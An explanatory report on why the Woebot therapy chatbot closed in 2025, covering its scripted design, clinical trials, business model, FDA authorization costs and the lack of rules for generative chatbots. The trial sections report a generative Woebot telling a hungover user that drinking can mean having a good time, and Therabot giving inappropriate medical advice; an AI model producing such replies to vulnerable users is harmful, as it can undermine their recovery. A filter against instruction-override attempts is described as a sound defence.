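# The 2025 closure of the Woebot therapy chatbot and the reasons given for it

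## What Woebot was and how its app was withdrawn

Woebot was a smartphone chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Woebot Health, a San Francisco company founded by clinical research psychologist Alison Darcy, launched the chatbot in 2017 and retired the app on June 30, 2025. Darcy blamed the closure on the cost of meeting US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements and the lack of guidance from the agency, which regulates medical devices, on products built on newer kinds of AI, according to Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025), a newsletter from the health news outlet STAT.

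Woebot was a scripted chatbot, meaning that people wrote its replies in advance and the software used rules to select which one to show. Most chatbots that people now call AI, such as ChatGPT, are generative. They run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that generates new text for each reply, so nobody can check their exact words beforehand.

### A conversation with Woebot

Woebot Health's *Companion Guide for Exploring Woebot for Adults* (2024) describes a sample session with "Andre", a fictional user under heavy stress at work. In the opening mood check-in, Andre reports feeling anxious. When the app asks about the problem, Andre mentions being nervous about a meeting on Thursday. The app then offers an exercise, which Andre can decline. Andre accepts and enters the thoughts behind the anxiety, including "I'm going to get fired." Further prompts help Andre label the distortion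 in that thought (in CBT, a distortion is a habitual error of thinking, such as treating a feared outcome as a fact). Andre then rewrites the thought more accurately.

Andre carries out most of the therapy himself. The software has to pick a suitable exercise and present its steps in order, which requires little understanding of Andre's job or Thursday's meeting. A reporter who tried the chatbot for Quartz's *This robot wants to help you control your emotions* followed much the same routine, typing three anxious thoughts, rewriting one of them, and then reading a short lesson on language and CBT.

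Woebot's conversations followed a decision tree, a branching map of possible exchanges. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) described a tree with suggested responses at each step and a few points where users could type freely. Users mostly tapped the prepared answer that fitted them best, according to Built In's *This Mental Health Chatbot Uses Humor to Get Users to Open Up*.

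When a user did type something, the app used natural language processing to sort the text into a category and pick the next part of the script. In an example from Woebot Health (2024), a user worried that their coworkers didn't like them. The software classified this as both stress or anxiety and a relationship problem, and the app asked the user whether that was right. Other classifiers identified the user's mood and current activity, or detected replies that didn't address the prompt. Another checked for language that might indicate a crisis. If it found any, the app offered a list of emergency numbers and suicide hotlines, but no staff monitored conversations in real time.

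The advantage of this approach was that the company controlled what Woebot said. Writers composed the conversations and clinicians worked on them, so the company could read every line before any patient did. Harvard D3's *Woebot* describes a bank of pre-approved messages. During the first trial, a user who reported loneliness would see a reply beginning "I'm so sorry you're feeling lonely", which had been written in advance for everyone who reported it.

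The drawback was that Woebot was rigid. Ten participants in that trial complained that the bot could not understand some of their answers or got confused by unexpected ones, four had conversations that looped, and two found the exchanges repetitive. An LLM could have responded to nearly anything they typed and tailored its replies to their situation, but it might have answered the same message differently the next day, and no clinician would have reviewed its answers before users saw them.

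Woebot Health kept using scripts in the product it sold. In October 2024 the company was still advertising a "rule-based approach as opposed to Generative AI" in its booklet for clinics, *Woebot, your behavioral health copilot* (2024). But its researchers also ran a trial of a generative version, which Campellone, Flom and colleagues report in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*.

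### Launch, first trial and funding

Woebot started on Facebook Messenger in 2017 (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025) and had its own iPhone and Android apps by July 2018.

The first randomized trial of Woebot was published in the year it launched, and Darcy was one of the three authors. Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through a university community and assigned them to two weeks of Woebot or to a government e-book about depression among college students. Depression scores fell more in the Woebot group, by a margin the researchers called moderate (0.44 standard deviations), while anxiety at the end did not differ significantly between the groups. The study was small and unblinded, with no later follow-up, and 31% of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. Because the e-book did not teach CBT, the trial could not separate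 the effect of the chat format from that of the CBT lessons.

The company told users in Woebot's *Frequently asked questions* (2018) that the study had found significant reductions in both anxiety and depression compared with the control group. This was correct for depression but not for anxiety, which fell in both the Woebot and e-book groups among people who finished the study.

Investors were still enthusiastic. Woebot Health raised $8 million in 2018, $90 million in 2021, and then $9.5 million from Leaps by Bayer, the investment arm of the German company Bayer. When it announced the last investment in March 2022, Woebot Health (2022) put its total funding at $123.5 million. Refractor's *Therapy shock*, an article written shortly before the closure, gives almost the same total, $123 million, so the company had apparently announced no significant new investment in the three years before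 it retired the app.

The FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved the app, which Woebot Health described to clinicians as a "general wellness or support tool". The FDA defines a general wellness product as a low-risk product that promotes healthy living without claiming to treat a disease, and it generally does not review such products. Selling software as a treatment requires marketing authorization, the FDA's permission to sell a medical device for a stated medical use. Woebot Health had a separate prescription product, WB001, in development for postpartum depression. In 2021, WB001 received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation, which gives a promising device closer contact with reviewers and priority review but does not permit its sale.

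### From open access to access codes

In its 2018 FAQ, the company encouraged anyone to try Woebot, which was free, but warned that this "may change" as it worked towards a sustainable business. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, a study of the app's users, drew on 100,009 registrations between November 2019 and April 2020 and another 77,203 from six weeks in the summer of 2020.

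Users in Britain, where some charities offered the app to the workers they support, were the first to lose access. GroceryAid's *Woebot Update* told grocery workers that they would lose access on March 31, 2023, because Woebot Health had changed its business focus. Racing Welfare (2023), which serves people in horse racing and had offered the app since 2020, announced that Woebot would stop being available to UK users on April 24. Its users would get two warning emails and could download their side of the conversations before Woebot Health deleted all user data on May 1.

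The American change is harder to date. A privacy review by the Mozilla Foundation, updated on April 25, 2023, still described a free chatbot that people could simply download. By April 2024, Woebot Health stated on its web page *Working on yourself, made easier* that it accepted new users only in the United States, and only if they were in a study or had an access code from a healthcare provider, employer or other partner. The company must have shut out the general public between those dates.

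Woebot Health explained the change by saying that people had "the best experience" with its products under the supervision of a healthcare provider. That may well be true, but the change also suited a company that needed paying customers. The shift towards institutional customers was well under way before the closure. Open Minds' *Virtua Health & Woebot Health Partner To Provide Adjunct Therapy To Consumers* reports that Virtua Health, a New Jersey hospital system, began offering the app to adults waiting for a behavioural health appointment, under an arrangement announced in October 2023. The following July, Woebot Health's *Woebot for Adults Instructions for Use* (2024) told clinicians that the company did not currently offer paid subscriptions to individuals. By October 2024 the company was selling monthly subscriptions to health systems, which could distribute the app to adults and to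 teenagers aged 13 and over.

Getting access to Woebot could take several steps for a teenager. Under a procedure in Woebot Health's *Provider FAQs* (2024), a clinician recommended the app and notified a care coordinator. The coordinator sent the patient a single-use code through the clinic's messaging system, then checked whether the patient had read the message.

The term "consumer app" suited Woebot in 2018 but no longer described it well when it closed in 2025. The app still needed no prescription, and anyone could find it in Apple's store, listed as free. But the company, legally named Woebot Labs, warned in that listing that people without an access code would not be able to use it. In early 2025, a new user without a code could not start a conversation, even by offering to pay. The restriction applied only to new users, so some people who had signed up before it was introduced may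 have kept their accounts to the end.

Nobody outside the company seems to know how many people were still using Woebot in its last months, but the number was probably far smaller than the 1.5 million users cited in coverage of the closure. That figure is a lifetime total, which the store listing gives as the number of people who had ever talked to Woebot. Harvard D3 reported 1.5 million downloads in September 2023, and a year later the company used the same number for people it had supported. The total would be expected to change little once the public could no longer join, although rounding could hide some growth.

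### The closure

Woebot Health announced by email in April 2025 that it would retire the app. HLTH, an organizer of health-industry conferences, reported on April 28 that users could download their conversation history until the app closed on June 30, and that the company had pledged to anonymize all account data after July 31. The email apparently did not give a reason. Refractor noted before the closure that the company had not yet released a statement on it, and Darcy's explanation did not appear until July.

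The April notice gave users at least nine weeks to save their chats, though some later accounts say the app vanished overnight. Stella Labs' *Woebot Shut Down*, a vendor's blog post recommending other therapy chatbots, tells readers they are probably among 1.5 million people who opened Woebot one morning and found it gone without warning. That figure is the app's lifetime total, but the post treats all those people as current users. Someone who missed the email could still have been surprised by the closure.

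The app closed on schedule. Aguilar reported on July 3 that the company had shut down its core product that week. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* (Jackson, Yeates and colleagues, 2026) dates the app's withdrawal from public use to June 2025. Participants in that trial had used Woebot before it closed. According to Agentic Directory's *Woebot*, a software listing that cites the company, people can no longer create accounts or access existing ones.

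Akron Children's, a pediatric health system in Ohio, signed a three-year partnership in 2023 to offer Woebot to patients aged 13 to 17. The app closed in 2025, before the partnership was due to end in 2026.

The data terms also differed from those in Britain two years earlier, when the company promised to delete users' data. In 2025 it promised to anonymize the data, which means removing whatever ties a record to a particular person. The company can still keep the rest of the record, which for a therapy app may include years of typed worries. The Mozilla Foundation had cautioned in its review that chats without identifying details could, under some circumstances, be traced back to the people who wrote them. Users who wanted their conversations erased completely had reason to ask for deletion before the deadline.

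### What the company kept

Woebot Health retired its app but stayed in business. Aguilar reported that Darcy was not winding the company down and that a team of nine was working on a new product that would avoid the FDA. Aguilar did not say what the product was or whether it would use an LLM.

As of early December 2026, neither Woebot Health nor Darcy was known to have announced a new product. In June 2026 a Woebot Health web page still listed Darcy as founder and chief executive, along with a board that included a partner at the investment firm NEA. This is weak evidence that the company was still active, since a web page can stay up long after work has stopped.

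## The first reason: the cost of FDA authorization

### Darcy's account

Darcy explained the closure in an interview with Mario Aguilar, which STAT published on July 2, 2025, two days after the app closed. In that account, the company first had trouble with the FDA's requirements. Aguilar wrote in the next day's newsletter that their cost and difficulty were already a problem before Woebot Health started trying to add generative AI to the chatbot. The lack of guidance on LLMs was a further problem.

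Some retellings leave out this order. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), a paper on evaluating mental-health AI, lists both the cost of FDA requirements and the arrival of LLMs as the primary factors. But if Aguilar has the order right, Woebot Health would have struggled with the FDA even if it had kept to scripts, and its record with a scripted product should show signs of that difficulty.

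It is hard to tell how much of the wording is Darcy's. A blog post, *The Woebot Obituary*, quotes Darcy as telling STAT that the shutdown was "largely attributable to the cost and challenge" of meeting the FDA's requirements. Aguilar's newsletter has almost the same phrase in the reporter's own voice, so the words are probably Aguilar's. In the summary line for *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), STAT also paraphrased Darcy as saying that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it. The substance presumably came from Darcy, but a word like "largely" shouldn't carry much weight.

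The newsletter doesn't put a figure on the cost. The steps that the FDA requires give some idea of where the money goes.

### How a therapy app gets authorization

The process starts with what a company says its software is for. In its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the FDA defined digital mental health medical devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. Two apps that teach the same exercises can therefore have different legal status. In October 2024, Woebot Health advertised its ordinary app as help with "sadness and low mood" and "anxious feelings and stress", which are not diagnoses. WB001 also used the Woebot chatbot to deliver CBT, but the company presented it as a treatment for postpartum depression.

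A company with a medical device then chooses a route to authorization. Under the 510(k) route, it has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, which means the product has the same intended use and no technical differences that raise new kinds of safety questions. The De Novo route is for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable device to compare it to. The company has to show that the likely benefits outweigh the risks. If it succeeds, the FDA creates a new category that later products can enter through a 510(k).

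De Novo is the harder route because the first company has to explain the technology to the FDA. Kintsugi, a startup whose software looked for signs of depression in voices, closed after pursuing it. Its chief executive, Grace Chang, said the company spent a lot of time teaching the FDA about AI, according to TechYes' *Depression detecting ai kintsugi clinical ai startup shut down*.

WB001 could probably have avoided the De Novo pathway. The FDA created a category for computerized behavioral therapy in 2017, when it authorized an addiction app from Pear Therapeutics. In April 2024 it cleared a postpartum depression app from Curio Digital Therapeutics in the same category through a 510(k). The clearance letter, *MamaLift Plus* (2024), states that the app is substantially equivalent to devices already on the market.

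The company must next gather evidence. For a new treatment claim, this usually means running a pivotal trial, the main study supporting the application. The FDA aims to review a 510(k) within 90 days and a De Novo request within 150, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. It decided on Curio's application 517 days after receiving it, according to the device database entry *K223515 MamaLift Plus*.

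The application fee for FDA authorization is small compared with the cost of a clinical trial. For fiscal year 2025, the FDA charged $24,335 for a 510(k) and $162,235 for a De Novo request, with discounts of about 75% for companies with annual sales of $100 million or less. In JAMA Internal Medicine in 2018, Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated that the pivotal trials behind newly approved drugs cost a median of $19 million, with the middle half between about $12 million and $33 million. An app trial should be much cheaper, since there is no drug to manufacture and less medical monitoring. But even at a tenth of the low end of that range, a trial would cost about $1.2 million, or about 50 times the full 510(k) fee.

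Even a fairly cheap online study can cost more than the fee. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) offered each participant up to $175 in gift cards. If all 267 people in the analysis earned the maximum, the gift cards alone cost almost $47,000.

Authorization also brings standing costs, such as regulatory staff and a quality system that documents how the company designs, tests and fixes its software. Woebot Health had paid for at least some of this. *Making behavioral health radically accessible*, a case study by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), mentions the company's certification under ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices.

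FDA authorization allows a company to sell its product, but no insurer has to pay for it. Each insurer decides for itself, and may want evidence of savings as well as of benefit. In a podcast summarized by Woebot Health, Darcy argued that health startups had to be especially strategic about demonstrating savings, which is hard for preventive care because the return may not show up immediately.

### What happened to WB001

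WB001 was an eight-week program that combined CBT with parts of interpersonal therapy, a talking therapy that focuses on relationships and changes in role. Woebot Health started its first randomized trial of the program in November 2020. The trial-listing site Syfrah (2020) gives an enrollment of 83 for the trial, which was open to women with mild to moderate postpartum depression. One group used WB001 and the other used a sham, an interactive app with educational material but no CBT or conversation. This was a better comparison than the e-book in Woebot's 2017 trial because both groups were given an app.

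The FDA granted the Breakthrough Device designation in May 2021, before the last participant had reached the main eight-week assessment that June. The trial had no final result yet, so the designation is little evidence of whether WB001 worked. Closer contact with the FDA could save time, but the company still had to run and pay for a pivotal trial.

Darcy and seven coauthors described WB001 and its early results in a 2022 article in *Expert Review of Medical Devices*. The journal later retracted the article and republished it with corrections. Its *Statement of Retraction* attributed the problems to honest errors: misnumbered references, and 22 unauthorized duplicate users in a separate trial with adolescents. Neither error undermines the postpartum data.

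The pivotal trial began on November 16, 2022. When the first patient enrolled, Femtech Insider reported that Woebot Health hoped WB001 would be the first product of its kind to win clearance. The design was demanding, judging by the registry entry reproduced in trials.co's *Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic*. Eight clinics in five states would screen women in person and randomly assign them to eight weeks of WB001 or an educational app, in addition to their usual care. Participants, investigators and the people scoring the results would not know which app each participant had. The main outcome was the change in a clinician's six-item rating of depression. IQVIA, a large company that runs clinical trials for others, was a collaborator.

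Woebot Health stopped the trial on May 10, 2023, with seven women enrolled. The registry lists the reason as "Internal company decision". The company also withdrew a planned six-month follow-up study of WB001 users before anyone joined and gave the same reason, according to *A Six-Month Prospective Follow-Up Study of WB001*.

Neither entry mentions money, but the trial looks as if it was going to be slow and expensive. To qualify, a woman had to be within 92 days of giving birth, with depression that was neither too mild nor too severe, and already receiving care that was regularly scheduled or had been stable for at least four weeks. When Woebot Health announced the designation, it estimated that almost 60% of women with symptoms of postpartum depression never get a diagnosis, and that fewer than a quarter of those who screen positive receive follow-up care. The company was therefore recruiting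 from the small group of women whom the health system had identified and treated within about three months of giving birth.

Recruiting online was much easier. Ajayi and colleagues tested a related Woebot program for postpartum mood and anxiety, and 296 people consented between February 2023 and January 2024. Participants didn't need a diagnosis or a clinic visit, and the control group waited eight weeks for the app. However, the researchers had to exclude a wave of fraudulent sign-ups, a few of which had already received gift cards.

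The results were not encouraging for anyone planning another pivotal trial. Among the 97 participants who had depressive symptoms at the start, scores on a 24-point questionnaire fell by 0.7 points with Woebot and didn't change on the waitlist. This is a small effect (0.16 standard deviations). Stress fell significantly more in the Woebot group, but it was an exploratory outcome. The sponsor had ended enrollment well short of the planned 450 people, so the study was too small to settle whether the program reduced depression.

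If the true effect were 0.16, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need around 1,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing WB001 with a sham app would probably make the effect smaller still, because people using something tend to improve more than people who are waiting. WB001 might have done better in women with diagnosed depression. But follow-up in the online study should have ended around mid-2024, so Woebot Health probably knew of this weak result about a year before it closed the app.

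The pivotal trial's results cannot settle the matter either. Woebot Health posted the data to the registry in February 2025 (Syfrah, 2022), but the trial's two groups included only seven women in total, far too few to show whether WB001 worked.

There is no public sign that Woebot Health ever applied for authorization of WB001. The FDA publishes the applications it clears but generally keeps pending and failed ones confidential, so an unsuccessful filing is possible, though it seems unlikely because the application would have lacked its main evidence. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes Woebot as having shut down "while seeking FDA approval", which is only loosely true. The company did remain interested in FDA authorization. DiMe's case study describes continuing correspondence with the agency and a plan for products ranging from general wellness to FDA-cleared,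 and the October 2024 booklet cites trials of another investigational device, Woebot for Mood & Anxiety. But the only known pivotal trial had ended two years before the closure.

The history of WB001 fits Darcy's account in one respect. Woebot Health ran into trouble seeking authorization for a scripted product, and it gave up the attempt long before it closed the app. That it gave up because of cost is an inference. The company had raised more than $120 million by then, so it could have afforded a pivotal trial if it had expected the trial to pay off.

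### Eight years without authorization

It is unclear why the cost of FDA authorization would force Woebot to close, since it had operated without authorization since 2017, as the company told customers in its booklets.

Legally, Woebot could have stayed available without FDA authorization as a general wellness product, as long as the company made no treatment claims. That restriction weakened the sales pitch, because Woebot Health could tell a hospital that the app supported patients but not that it treated their depression. The company's 2024 booklet went about as far as it could. It promoted the ordinary app with results from a trial of Woebot for Mood & Anxiety, which the footnotes identified as an investigational device that the FDA had not evaluated.

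In April 2020 the FDA announced that during the COVID-19 emergency it would not object if companies distributed certain low-risk software for psychiatric disorders without first getting a 510(k). This let companies offer apps as treatments for conditions such as depression and anxiety, which wellness status does not allow. The emergency ended on May 11, 2023, and the policy ended on November 7 of that year. Companies that had relied on it then had to have an application under review or stop making medical claims.

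When the policy ended, companies lost a temporary way to sell treatments the FDA hadn't authorized. This didn't outlaw wellness apps, and Woebot ran for another 19 months, so the end of the policy can't by itself explain why the app closed.

The better explanation is revenue. By 2025 Woebot depended on institutions to pay for it. In April, the month users learned of the closure, Darcy said at the TED conference that a network of health services was covering the price, according to Good Good Good's *Woebot makes the case for AI therapy in new TED Talk*. A health system generally pays for a wellness app out of its own budget, but it may be able to bill an insurer for an authorized treatment that it prescribes.

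In January 2025, Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, introduced billing codes for digital mental health treatment. The codes covered only devices that the FDA had authorized in the behavioral therapy category, so Woebot could not be billed under them without authorization. Few new mothers are on Medicare, but private insurers often adopt its codes.

Woebot Health could have tried to earn income without authorization by charging users directly, as many wellness apps do, but it had chosen not to offer individual subscriptions. It depended on the FDA partly because it had decided to sell through the health system.

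### Companies that won authorization

Authorization would not have guaranteed revenue either. Pear Therapeutics had three authorized products, for substance use disorder, opioid use disorder and insomnia. Doctors had written tens of thousands of prescriptions for them, but Pear was never paid for many of these. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, blaming insurers' reluctance to pay, and its assets sold for about $6 million.

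Akili received De Novo authorization in 2020 for EndeavorRx, a video game that treats attention problems in children with ADHD. It struggled to get insurers to cover the game, and in 2023 it abandoned the prescription business, cut staff and began selling directly to consumers. That year it launched its game for adults under the FDA's pandemic policy, without waiting for authorization. In 2024 another company bought Akili for about $34 million, two years after a stock market listing valued it at around $1 billion.

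Pear's bankruptcy came about a month before Woebot Health stopped the WB001 trial. No one at the company is known to have linked the two, but any board weighing an expensive trial that spring would have noticed that Pear, the pioneer of prescription apps, had won FDA authorization three times and still run out of money. A trial costing several million dollars is a reasonable investment only if insurers will pay for the product afterwards. The cost of FDA authorization, which Darcy gave as a reason for the closure, may have been too high mainly because the likely return was so low.

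*Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* goes further, stating that most companies seeking FDA approval for non-AI mental health tools went bankrupt during or shortly after the process. That claim is too sweeping, since Akili, which made the best-known video game for ADHD, found a buyer, and other companies have continued to bring products through the process.

One of these is Rejoyn, which the FDA cleared in March 2024 for adults already taking antidepressants for major depression. It combines a memory exercise using pictures of emotional faces with short CBT lessons. Otsuka, a large Japanese drug company, developed it with Click Therapeutics and tested it against a sham app in a trial with 386 participants. Because Otsuka sold psychiatric drugs, it had money for the trial and already did business with the doctors who would prescribe the app. Woebot Health had no drug revenue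 and no comparable sales force. The FDA has continued to clear such products since the closure, including Motivista, a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, in July 2026 (Moen, 2026, *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*).

Curio fits Darcy's account poorly. It was a small company with no earlier 510(k) clearances, and it was targeting the same condition as WB001. The FDA received its application on November 22, 2022, six days after Woebot Health's pivotal trial began. A sham-controlled trial of MamaLift Plus had about 140 participants, far fewer than Rejoyn's. So a startup could get a postpartum depression app through the FDA, although clearance does not mean that Curio has made money from it.

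## The second reason: no settled FDA rules for generative chatbots

Curio and Otsuka won FDA clearance for apps with fixed content, but no company had won it for a therapy chatbot that composes its own replies, which Woebot Health was trying to build. The company was under pressure from general LLM chatbots such as ChatGPT, which had not gone through FDA review. Their users could type freely and get fluent answers that Woebot's menus could not match. Woebot Health wanted to use LLMs too, but the FDA had published no guidance on how to test a therapy product that relied on one.

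### Competition from general chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, two weeks after the WB001 pivotal trial began. People soon turned to it and its rivals for emotional support, though they weren't designed as therapy. In 2025, almost 20% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the office that audits federal programs for Congress.

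These chatbots could avoid FDA review because their makers did not present them as treatments. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, and a user treating it as a therapist doesn't make it a medical device. Woebot Health wanted to make a treatment claim, so it faced a heavier regulatory burden even though its product was more careful.

It is hard to say how much business Woebot Health lost because of this. Its customers by then were health systems, which were unlikely to give patients ChatGPT instead. But a patient with an access code could compare Woebot with the free chatbot on the same phone. Many patients probably used AI already, as 80% of participants said they did in a trial that the company ran in October 2023.

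### Why generative replies are hard to test

If a user says they are hungover, a scripted chatbot may pick the wrong reply, but a clinician could have read every possible reply before release. An LLM generates its reply a word or so at a time, usually with some randomness in each choice, so it may answer the same message differently the next day.

A participant in the October 2023 trial reported feeling hungover. The generative version of Woebot replied that this often comes from drinking too much, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories". That is a bad thing to tell someone who is trying to stop drinking, even if many people would find it harmless. No clinician could have removed the line beforehand, because the chatbot generated it in response to the participant's message.

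Testers can still send the chatbot thousands of messages and grade the replies, but that gives only an estimate of how often it goes wrong. Somebody has to decide which messages to try, which replies count as failures and how many failures are acceptable.

The model itself may also change. Woebot Health ran its trial on two OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft. OpenAI retired both from its own service in January 2024, about ten weeks after the last participant joined. A company could finish a two-year pivotal trial and find that its supplier no longer offered the model it had tested. The FDA would still hold the company responsible, because it proposes to evaluate the finished product rather than the underlying model (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

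A developer would have to show that the chatbot helps patients, as with any treatment, and also address some less familiar problems. The FDA warned in its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) that a generative device may invent information, produce biased or inappropriate content, or omit something medically important. Patients may also misread its replies or get worse while using it.

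Crisis response needs its own tests. A developer would want to know how many users in danger the software misses and how many others it flags by mistake. Lowering one number tends to raise the other. The developer also has to decide what happens after a flag. Woebot offered a list of hotlines. Other products alert a clinician, which is probably safer but means paying someone to be on call.

The FDA lets companies plan for later updates through a predetermined change control plan. In its application, a company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA agrees, the company can make those changes without applying again. This works well when the company controls its own software, but a company that uses another company's LLM may not know what the next version will do. In slides on mental-health devices, the FDA (2025) asked how specific such a plan can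 be, given the technology.

So a developer in 2025 could have worked out most of the topics to cover. It could not have looked up the pass marks.

### Woebot Health's trial of a generative version

Campellone and colleagues, all at Woebot Health, randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a generative version of Woebot for Mood & Anxiety (81 people) or the scripted version (79) for two weeks. They excluded people who had suicidal plans or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year.

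Both versions offered only a few features, mainly an exercise for challenging negative thoughts and a gratitude journal. In the generative version, the LLM wrote replies inside these exercises, but participants never had direct access to it. Software first screened each typed message for signs that the user might harm themselves or someone else. If it flagged a message, it did not send it to the LLM and offered the user a list of helplines. A second filter caught off-topic messages, including attempts to override the chatbot's instructions.

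Every request to the LLM included rules that clinicians had helped write, such as not to diagnose or give medical advice. Microsoft's content filter then checked the exchange for harmful material, and a final check screened for banned words and formatting errors. Before the trial, testers posed as 42 invented users and saw no violations.

| Measure | Generative version | Scripted version |
|---|---|---|
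| Problem summaries that users confirmed as accurate | 98% (286 of 292) | 69% (178 of 258) |
| Satisfaction, out of 32 | 23.5 | 24 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Average conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The generative version was much better at describing a user's problem back to them, a weakness participants had complained about in Woebot's first trial. But users were no more satisfied with it and didn't use it more. They also seem to have had trouble telling the versions apart. In the generative group, 66% correctly identified their version, compared with 34% in the scripted group. If everyone had to pick one, about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version.

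After the trial, staff read all 2,207 of the LLM's replies and found none that broke the rules against advice, diagnosis, offensive language or off-topic answers. They noted four replies that were undesirable but broke no rule. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had typed something in Spanish, and the fourth was the reply about the hangover.

Finding no failures in 2,207 replies is encouraging, but some could still occur at scale. When testers find no failures in a sample, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the sample size (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, assuming that failures are independent). Here that is about one reply in 740. The trial produced about 27 generated replies per person, so 10,000 similar users would receive about 270,000 in two weeks. Up to about 370 of those could break a rule without contradicting the trial's result.

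The trial also left the most dangerous situation, a user in crisis, largely untested. The screening software flagged at least one message from about a quarter of the generative group and 17% of the scripted group. The review afterwards graded the LLM's replies, so it could not show how many users in crisis the software had missed. The researchers also did not report whether either version reduced depression or anxiety.

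The paper's conclusion is the closest thing to a public interpretation of the trial by Darcy, its last author. It presents the results as initial evidence that generative AI can work in a mental-health product "with the right guardrails and process", and adds that much is still to be learned about how to develop and regulate it. That conclusion is fair if "work" means that the chatbot kept to its rules and users liked it about as much as the old one.

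The dates support part of Darcy's account. Woebot Health had a working generative version 20 months before it retired the app, so basic engineering was not the obstacle. But a year after the trial, the company was still advertising scripts to clinics as an advantage. Some customers may have preferred scripts. The company also had little reason, based on the trial, to expect that an LLM would make people use Woebot more.

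### The Therabot trial

Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College did measure symptoms in a randomized trial of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot. NEJM AI published the trial in March 2025, three months before Woebot closed. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot while the other 104 waited for access.

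According to Xi's (2026) summary, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, symptoms of all three conditions fell more with Therabot than on the waitlist. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire dropped by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waitlist. After eight weeks, the drops were 7.9 and 4.2. These results were far better than those from Woebot Health's online postpartum study, which also used a waitlist, though the two studies recruited very different people.

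However, staff on the Dartmouth team read the messages after they went out. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate messages from Therabot, such as medical advice. These 28 interventions amounted to about one for every four users. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by staff, and a company planning to sell it without supervision could not assume the same safety record.

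The waitlist control also weakens the case for authorization, because it is easier to beat than the sham apps used in the Rejoyn and MamaLift Plus trials. Heinz and colleagues showed that researchers can run a randomized trial of a generative chatbot, and that such a chatbot deserves a larger trial. They did not show that it works better than a sham, that it is safe without staff reading the conversations, or that the results would hold if the model changed.

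### FDA policy up to December 2026

When Woebot closed, the FDA had held one advisory meeting on generative AI in medical devices, in November 2024. FDA background papers for the meeting carried a disclaimer that they were neither draft nor final guidance. In January 2025 the agency issued draft guidance on AI devices in general, but did not set out what evidence a therapy chatbot would need. That September, Aguilar (2025) wrote that the FDA had still not offered clear guidance on how developers might seek approval for generative products that claim to treat conditions such as depression.

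The FDA's advisers discussed mental health specifically on November 6, 2025. They considered a hypothetical prescription LLM chatbot for adults with major depression and made recommendations on trials, labeling and monitoring after sale, according to the law firm Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). The FDA told them that it had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, none for mental health, and fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices that did not use AI.

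In January 2026 the FDA loosened its policy on general wellness products. The change mainly helped makers of wearables. According to Eurofins' *Regulatory must reads*, companies could now market non-invasive devices that measure things like blood pressure for wellness purposes without review. The change did not give makers of therapy chatbots a way to claim that their products treat depression. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the trade publication MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not changed how it regulates AI software that counts as a medical device.

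The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, which opened to applicants that same January, matters more for companies like Woebot Health. A company in the pilot can ask the agency not to enforce the authorization requirement while clinicians use its device with patients in a Medicare payment experiment. Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. The company collects data on patients' outcomes, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorization eventually. The agency plans to accept about ten companies in each of four clinical areas.

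Limbic, one of the first four participants, has an AI voice agent that delivers 20-minute CBT sessions by telephone. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy with Medicare*. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, said the company submitted more than 100 pages of documentation, including nine peer-reviewed studies. He described the Medicare experiment's payment rates as pretty low.

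On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, its fullest account so far of how it might regulate them. The agency would judge risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that treats severely depressed people without supervision would presumably score high on both. The FDA also proposes testing generative AI devices somewhat as medical boards test doctors, with exams first and supervision afterwards. It suggests that LLM developers could file confidential information with the agency, which device makers using their models could then cite. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring later.

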